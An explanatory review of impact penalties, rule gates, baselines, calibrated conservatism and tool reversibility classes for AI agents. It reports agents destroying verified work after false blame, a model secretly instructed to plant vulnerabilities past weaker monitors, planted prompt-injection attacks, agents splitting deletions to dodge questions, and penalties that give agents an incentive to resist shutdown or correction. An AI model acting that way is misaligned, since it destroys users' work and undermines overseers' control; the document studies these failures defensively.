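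Fourteen recent models damaged the work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6-Sol removed the certificate even though it recognised that there was no replacement and that removing it would disable the site's secure connections.

The researchers tried three remedies:

- A rule in the agent's instructions required new evidence that anyone could check in the agent's workspace before it deleted or reversed verified work.
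- A gate outside the model stopped irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action a second time.
- A second version of the gate did this only when the recent conversation suggested that the agent was accepting false blame or ignoring evidence.

The tests used two models, GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its actions. A separate program measured harm by replaying a fixed set of later events, such as visits to the website, and calculating the share that failed.

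| Remedy | Average share of later events that failed | Runs with any damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 41.9% |
| Written rule | 11.4% | 13.2% |
| Gate on all irreversible actions | 9.6% | 11.9% |
| Gate with warning signals | 8.9% | 10.8% |

The gate with warning signals reduced average harm by 74%, the simple gate by 72% and the rule by 67%. The rule was best at stopping agents from accepting false blame, while the gates did more to limit the damage once an agent had accepted it. The benchmark supplied the warning signals, so using that gate elsewhere would require another way to detect the problem.

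These averages combine settings with very different results. For MiniMax-M3 in the Claude Code harness, 3.3% of later events failed with the rule and 8.6% with the simple gate, but for GPT-5.6-Sol in the Codex harness, 29.8% failed with the rule and 12.9% with the gate. Because the model has to apply the rule itself, the rule is only as reliable as the model's behaviour in that harness. The gate doesn't depend on the model's willingness to comply, but it will let an action through if the agent cites evidence that looks good enough.

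The gate resembles an impact penalty because it responds to irreversible changes without a list of what people value. Unlike a graded penalty, it doesn't subtract points from the agent's reward, and it treats the loss of one file the same as the loss of 600. It also requires the same kind of evidence as the rule, so forged evidence in the workspace could defeat both.

All the accusations in the test were false, so an agent that never changed anything would get a perfect score. The results therefore don't show how often the rule or the gate would block a correction that the work needed.

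Mao and colleagues did not test the rule and the simple gate together, and the effect of using both can't be worked out from the separate totals. If each only prevented damage and their failures were independent, about 3.7% of runs would still have damage. If the gate failed only in runs where the rule also failed, the figure would be 11.9%, and adding the rule to the gate would not have reduced damage.

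## What happens when the two are combined?

Designers can add knowledge of what people mind to an impact penalty in several ways. They can weight the changes inside the deviation measure, rule out some plans before the penalty applies, choose a safer baseline, have the agent ask a person about high-impact plans, or record in advance which tools have irreversible effects. None of these designs removes interference, offsetting, coverage gaps and mislabelled values all at once, and some add a fault that neither the penalty nor the constraints have alone.

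### Values as weights in the penalty

Relative reachability and attainable utility are versions of one formula, which Krakovna and colleagues call a value difference:

d = sum over sources of value x of w_x × f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(actual))

A source of value is anything the agent might later reach or achieve. V_x is how well the agent could do so from a given state, w_x is the source's weight, and f determines which differences count. Relative reachability uses states as its sources, while attainable utility uses auxiliary rewards. Both measures weight all sources equally.

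Krakovna and colleagues point out that people often care much more about keeping access to some states than to others. They suggest using human feedback to learn how much weight to give each state.

On the server, each file would be a source of value. If the dataset counts as w ordinary files, the penalty for deleting it exceeds the penalty for deleting the 400 logs only when w is above 400, whatever the penalty weight λ. If w is 1,000, the agent deletes the logs. If the program that sets the weights mistakes the dataset for an ordinary file, w is 1 and the agent deletes the dataset as before. A smaller error, such as setting w to 390, has the same result.

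In the earlier repair, giving the dataset extra weight halved the penalty for deleting ordinary files because the designer divided by the new total weight. If the designer instead keeps dividing by 1,000, the penalty for deleting the logs stays at 4 and the penalty for deleting the dataset rises to 10.

Coverage gaps are less dangerous with weights than with a rule, because an unlabelled file keeps its ordinary weight. A plan that deletes 600 unlabelled customer records still has a d of 0.6. But a single precious file stays almost unprotected if nobody has labelled it.

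Interference and offsetting come from the baseline, so weights don't remove them and can make them worse. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent loses 0.01 points when a colleague deletes one of her own files. If that file has a weight of 1,000, the agent loses 10 points, the whole reward for the task, and has a thousand times more reason to stop her.

Krakovna and colleagues did not test learned weights, and Lindner and colleagues still listed how to specify such values as an open problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* takes its values from the agent's own estimates. The agent imagines other situations, estimates how good each state would be in them, and receives a penalty when an action leaves these estimates lower than doing nothing would. If the agent imagines the wrong situations, its values will be wrong too.

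### An objective revealed later

A weight needs some justification, and one is that somebody may want the thing later. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) work out when an agent should keep its options open for this reason.

They describe a game between a person and an agent. The person knows the true reward function, while the agent knows only how probable each candidate is. The agent learns nothing more until the person reveals the true function at a random time, and it pursues that function from then on. Similarly, the cooks in an empty restaurant don't know which dish a customer will order, so they should be ready to make a range of likely ones.

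Turner and colleagues prove that the agent's expected score in this game has two parts:

expected score = average reward collected before the revelation + discounted ability to pursue the revealed objective

The average reward weights each candidate objective by its probability. If every state has the same average reward, or if later rewards count as much as immediate ones, the agent should care only about its options. It should care only about the average reward if every state leaves it equally able to pursue what comes next, or in the limit as the expected wait for the revelation grows.

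Suppose that breaking the vase saves the agent 2 points, that a whole vase will be worth 10 points if the person later asks for flowers, and that half of the possible objectives involve flowers. Let c be the chance that the person reveals an objective at all. If we ignore the discount, keeping the vase is worth 10 × 0.5 × c points, which exceeds 2 only when c is above 0.4, so an agent that expects nobody to correct it has no reason to go around the vase.

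The problem becomes easier to compute if the revelation has the same probability p at every step. The agent can then treat it as an ordinary task with this reward for each state:

reward for a state = (1 − p) × average reward + p × average of the best it could achieve from there

Turner and colleagues also rewrite this as a penalty for having fewer options than an idle agent would have. The penalty weight λ is then p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that a correction arrives at each step. For example, λ is about 0.01 when p is 1%, and 1 when p is 50%. This gives the designer a reason to choose a particular λ, at least within the game.

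The result does not show that attainable utility preservation (AUP) is the right method. In the rewritten formula, the idle agent's options are the same whatever the real agent does, so subtracting them doesn't affect the real agent's choices. This leaves only a bonus for having more options, whereas AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived any existing method as a solution to the game.

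A bonus for options can also be dangerous. The paper warns that an agent sharing the world with people might stop them from correcting it, because avoiding correction would leave it better able to pursue its current objective. The game rules this out by assuming that the agent's actions don't affect when the revelation happens.

In the game, the probabilities that the agent assigns to possible objectives represent its knowledge of what people mind. On the server, 400 logs that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being useful should count for much less than a dataset that somebody will probably want. If the agent assigns no probability to any objective that uses the dataset, the dataset is as unprotected as it would be with the wrong weight. Turner and colleagues note that these probabilities are hard to specify in practice.

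The experiments used two small grids to compare AUP with an agent that had no penalty. In one, the agent could push a crate into a corner, and in the other it could bump into a person walking back and forth. Episodes lasted 20 steps, and the score assumed that the agent learned the true objective at step 10.

| True objective | Crate | Walking person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random objectives | AUP did better on 780 | AUP did better on 493 |
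| Reach the goal without the side effect | AUP scored 472 higher | AUP scored 495 higher |
| The reverse of that objective | AUP scored 2 lower | AUP scored 20 lower |

The penalized agent lost little when the researchers reversed the objective, which suggests that it had kept its ability to pursue other goals. The random objectives favoured AUP, because its auxiliary rewards came from the same distribution. Even so, AUP did better on only about half of them in the second grid, and the researchers weren't sure why. A version that penalized gains in ability but rewarded losses behaved identically, so the experiment doesn't show whether AUP's treatment of losses matters. It also didn't test the combination, because neither agent had a common-sense constraint.

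### Rules first, then a penalty

A designer can also leave the penalty free of values and apply it only to plans that the rules permit:

maximise task reward − λ × d over the policies in C

Combining the two removes a coverage gap only when the unlisted harm is large by the penalty's measure. On the server, the rule protects a dataset in the research folder and the penalty protects the customer records. A dataset in an unlisted folder is still lost, because the rule permits both remaining plans and the penalty favours the one that destroys it. Similarly, if mislabelled values lead a learned constraint to permit a harmful plan, the penalty stops it only when d is high.

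A rule can also forbid a known case of interference or offsetting, such as taking a customer's sushi or putting a saved vase back on the belt. But the penalty still gives the agent the same incentive, and the agent may find another way to act on it. For example, an agent forbidden to touch the sushi could stand between the customer and the belt.

The two parts also over-block more together than either does alone, because a harmless plan has to get past both. Suppose the rules wrongly forbid 5% of harmless plans and the penalty wrongly rejects 10%. If these false alarms are independent, the combined rate is:

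1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145

Together, the penalty and the rules reject 14.5% of the agent's harmless plans. The rate would be 10% if the penalty rejected every harmless plan that the rules forbade, and 15% if the two never rejected the same harmless plan. When the two checks make the same mistakes, they block fewer harmless plans, but a harmful plan is more likely to get past both.

The losses grow over a long task. If each of ten harmless actions has an independent 14.5% chance of setting off a false alarm, the agent gets through all ten only about 21% of the time.

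### Rules that require action

A rule can forbid an action, but it can also require one, such as "put back whatever you move", which is close to the restore rules that Weld and Etzioni proposed. A rule of this second kind can clash with a penalty on change.

Suppose a task earns 10 points and requires the agent to move a crate. With the stepwise baseline, the agent gets a penalty of 6 for moving the crate and another 6 for putting it back, because both actions differ from standing still.

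| Design | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | Does the task and leaves the crate out | 4 |
| Rule only | Does the task and puts the crate back | 10 |
| Both | Nothing, because the task would score −2 | 0 |

Under both the impact penalty and the common-sense constraint, the agent won't do a task that it would do under either one alone. Making the constraint soft doesn't get the agent to put the crate back either. If it loses 3 points for leaving the crate out, it does the task and scores 1, but it leaves the crate out because it would lose 6 points by putting it back.

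The clash disappears if the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing since the start, because putting the crate back then brings the world closer to the baseline. But this baseline also gives the agent a reason to put the saved vase back on the belt. The designer could add a rule against undoing the result of the task, which would stop the agent from putting the vase back but still let it return the crate. Someone would have to specify that result, though, and a rule that keeps the vase in place might not keep it from being broken.

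*RLVP* recommends giving the agent credit for fulfilling a rule as well as a penalty for breaking one, since the agent can learn only what not to do from a penalty. In the crate example, the credit for putting the crate back would have to be above 6 points, and below 12 so that the agent couldn't gain by repeatedly moving crates out and back.

In *RLVP*'s tests, training with a penalty but no outcome reward reduced task success to zero in every run. Combining the penalty with an outcome reward did not make agents both successful and compliant every time. They did both reliably only when training also included credit for fulfilling rules, demonstrations of compliant behaviour and gradual adjustments. *RLVP* warns against using a learned judge to award the credit, because the agent may learn to exploit it. The penalties were for breaking rules that a program can check, so the tests don't show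 how the same method would work with a general impact penalty.

The designer could instead rank the rules and the penalty. Nayebi ranks five objectives in this way, including a version of AUP. If a rule that requires an action ranks above the penalty, the agent performs the action however large the penalty is, and the penalty affects only how the agent complies. Given a rule to report any fire, the agent could send one email to an address that nobody reads, since this follows the wording of the rule and changes very little.

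No published trial appears to have compared a rule alone, an impact penalty alone, and both together on the same tasks. The worked examples show that these problems can occur, but not how often.

### A safer baseline

Designers can also build human knowledge into the baseline. A driving agent is penalized for spilling coffee in the car if the baseline is a driver who follows the road and obeys the signals, but not if the baseline is an idle agent that crashes.

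The same change solves the red-light problem. The stepwise baseline restarts at every moment, so when the agent reaches the light, the program compares its action with what the default driver would do there, which is brake. The program therefore penalizes running the light but not braking. The agent also has no reason to undo its finished work, whereas a baseline of inaction since the start would give it one.

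But mistakes in the default now carry over into the penalty. Suppose the designer trains the default driver on recordings of people who speed. Keeping to the limit then counts as a deviation, and the agent loses points for driving legally. The penalty therefore gives the agent an incentive to speed, whereas the same mistake in a constraint would only have allowed it to.

The default also doesn't cover every situation. A policy for ordinary roads may do something dangerous on a flooded one, and the penalty would discourage the agent from doing anything else.

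In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested using a less capable policy as the default and added that AUP could then be seen as improving on that policy. How much the agent can improve on it depends on λ. A high λ keeps the agent close to the default even where the default is mediocre, so the designer needs a default that is useful as well as safe.

A commenter suggested comparing each possible next state with the current one, which would avoid the need for a default. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give the agent a strong reason to avoid being switched off. The agent is running now and could stay on, so letting someone shut it down would be a large change from the current state.

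### Calibrated conservatism

Overman and Bayati combine a chosen fallback, learned judgements and a penalty based on AUP. The main agent proposes several actions, including the fallback, and scores each one for usefulness. The program subtracts the overseers' penalty from each score, selects the action with the highest result, and then adjusts λ to keep the average loss near the target α. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first t + 1 steps is at most:

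α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) ÷ (t + 1)

Here λ₀ is the starting penalty weight, η is the size of the adjustments, and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the fallback. If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the average loss can exceed the target by up to 3.7 percentage points after 300 steps, and by up to about 0.4 points after 3,000.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even if an adversary chooses them, but it depends on three assumptions:

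- The fallback never causes any loss.
- Somebody reports every loss accurately.
- The overseers' scores give every action except the fallback a penalty above zero.

The third assumption fails when the overseers can't see the harm. Suppose a harmful action is 0.5 more useful than the fallback. If its penalty is 0.1, a λ of 5 stops it. If its penalty is 0.01, stopping it takes a λ of 50. If the overseers give it exactly the same scores as the fallback, no λ will stop it. So if the overseers see no difference between deleting "temp_old_3" and doing nothing, the penalty won't protect the dataset.

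The second assumption can be relaxed a little. Late reports and random errors in the reports each add to the bound an amount that shrinks over time. But if the reports consistently miss some of the harm, the resulting error may never shrink.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told the agent to put a security vulnerability in the highest-effort patch. Ten overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each saw only four random files from the project. The lowest-effort patch was the fallback.

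| Target rate of vulnerable patches | Vulnerable patches selected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but the agent gained little from its extra freedom. With a target of 5%, the agent solved about seven more of the 300 problems than the fallback did and selected 15 vulnerable patches. At every setting, the vulnerable patches it selected outnumbered the extra problems it solved. "Solved" means only that a patch passed the project's tests, so some of the solutions may have been vulnerable too. Always choosing the medium-effort patch, which never had a deliberate vulnerability, might have done better, but the main results don't include that policy.

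The absolute value in the penalty may account for some of the lost performance. If an overseer scores the fallback at 0.5, a good patch at 0.9 and a vulnerable one at 0.4, the good patch receives four times the penalty of the vulnerable one. Like AUP, the method therefore penalizes welcome changes, even though its overseers can tell good from bad.

The researchers also tried four ways of choosing the fallback. With a target of 10%, the rate of vulnerable patches was between 9.8% and 11.1% for all four, so adjusting λ compensates for different fallbacks. These rates don't measure which fallback leaves the agent most useful.

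Another test used text adventure games with moral choices. A language model counted the violations in each possible action, and the action with the fewest became the fallback. The loss was the number of violations above that minimum. In one game, the agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% with no penalty and 10.9% with a penalty calibrated to a target of 10%, while its average reward fell only from 54 to 49. If the language model missed the harm in an action, that action could become the fallback and have zero loss, so one mislabelled value would defeat both the penalty and its calibration.

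Because the penalty compares possible actions at each step, the agent has no built-in reason to stop other people's changes or reverse its finished work. An overseer that scored such actions inaccurately could still give it one.

Overman and Bayati compared their calibrated method with ordinary AUP, which uses a fixed λ, in a small simulation where an agent had to cross a grid without harming animals, whose numbers changed with the seasons. When both methods caused harm on about 22.5% of steps, the calibrated agent earned a reward of 70 and the agent with a fixed λ earned 62. The calibrated agent did less harm in a summer example but more in a winter one, because it was less cautious when there were fewer animals.

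They also compared the calibrated penalty with a majority vote, in which the overseers could reject a patch outright. This is similar to a learned constraint. On the software problems, the two methods did about equally well while the share of sabotaged patches stayed the same. When that share jumped from 20% to 80%, with a target of 5%, the vote let through 18.2% and the calibrated penalty let through 6.1%.

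The researchers compared the hybrid with a fixed penalty in one setting and with a kind of constraint in another, but never with both on the same tasks. In the animal world, the fixed penalty also used auxiliary rewards about harm to each species, so neither comparison included a value-free penalty.

### High impact as a reason to ask

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a high value of d to prompt the agent to ask the designer for feedback, rather than to lower its reward. They think this could help when a plan has both a high task reward and a high impact, but they didn't test it.

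If d only triggers questions, the agent no longer gains by lowering it, so the incentives for interference and offsetting disappear. These incentives return if questions delay the task and the agent earns more reward by finishing early. The baseline still affects which questions the agent asks. If the baseline is the server's starting state, a colleague who deletes 200 of her own files raises d to 0.2, and the agent may ask about changes it didn't make.

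Suppose the agent asks whenever a plan has a d above 0.1. It will ask before deleting the 400 useless logs, but not before deleting the dataset, which has a d of 0.001. To make it ask about the dataset, the designer would have to set the threshold so low that the agent asked about every deletion. With the stepwise baseline, the agent could also avoid asking about the logs by deleting them in five batches of 80, each with a d of 0.08. If d were measured from the start, the agent would ask at the second batch.

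A person can supply knowledge that the measure lacks, but only when the agent asks, and the person's answer can be wrong. Someone who doesn't recognise "temp_old_3" may agree to its deletion, and someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests may stop reading new ones carefully.

### Reversibility classes

The agent can ask fewer unnecessary questions if people record in advance which actions they could undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for the tools that language-model agents use:

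| Class | What can happen afterwards | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell the user |
| R2 | Another action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
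| R4 | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone |

An action is R1 only if somebody has saved the earlier state, the agent has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending private data to an outsider is therefore R4, even if the agent can delete the message later.

A tool's record gives its usual class and rules for particular inputs. For example, the class of a database tool may depend on whether the command reads or deletes data. If an action has several effects, the most serious one determines its class. Before the agent acts, a program looks up the class and by default asks the user about anything in R2, R3 or R4. A tool with no record and no trusted description from its maker counts as R4, so with this kind of coverage gap, the program asks the user instead of letting the agent cause harm without approval.

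The classes resemble an impact measure because they describe what people can undo, regardless of what those people value. They are also written constraints, because someone has to describe every tool. The gate checks only the agent's own calls and subtracts nothing from the agent's reward, so it adds no incentive for interference or offsetting. But a tool's record can omit an effect or list the wrong class.

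Waghmare and Sufi wrote draft records for 536 tools with AI help. Sufi then reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools. Only 75 of his ratings matched the drafts; 67 were higher and six were lower. For 139 of the 148, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches, and some of those proposals contained errors. The review therefore can't establish which labels were right, but it shows that the classes leave room for disagreement, for example over whether an automatic notification counts as telling an outsider.

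The researchers estimated how many questions the gate would generate by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In some runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agent read. The researchers could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action.

| Gate | Questions in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no question | Attack actions that trigger a question |
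|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only about severe actions | 1,087 | 312 of 770 | 9 of 29 |
| Asks about every change | 1,895 | 118 of 770 | 18 of 29 |
| Uses the classes and tracks what the agent has read | 1,904 | 119 of 770 | 29 of 29 |

The gate with the classes would have interrupted 85% of the successful harmless runs at least once. It averaged about 1.6 questions per harmless run. At half a minute per answer, an office with 200 such tasks a day would spend more than two and a half hours answering questions.

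The classes didn't reduce the number of questions compared with asking about every change. The gate that used them caught 11 more attacks than the simpler gate, but only because it treated visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. When the researchers treated these visits as ordinary reading, both gates caught 18. Nobody answered the questions in the replay, so it doesn't show how much harm the gate would prevent or how many tasks the agent would still complete. Waghmare and Sufi also didn't compare the classes with an impact penalty. They suggest combining the classes with the guard by Kang and colleagues, which searches for a way to undo each action, but haven't tested this.

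Saving a copy before each change could move more actions into R1 and reduce questions, but in the replay it removed only one question from the harmless runs. The copy also has to cover everything the action affects. The draft records listed a commit in Git, a system that tracks versions of files, as restorable. In one test, the documented way to undo a commit restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge.

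Whether an action is reversible can also depend on where it happens. The researchers closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost the text in a more elaborate editor. A single class for "close tab" would therefore be wrong in some of these cases.

Even an exact restoration can do harm if other people have carried on working. In another test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both changes. A method that merged the two versions kept the colleague's change, but when both had edited the same line, it left the file alone for a person to sort out. In a similar database test, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state.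 With that state as the baseline, d would be zero, even though the other person's row was gone.
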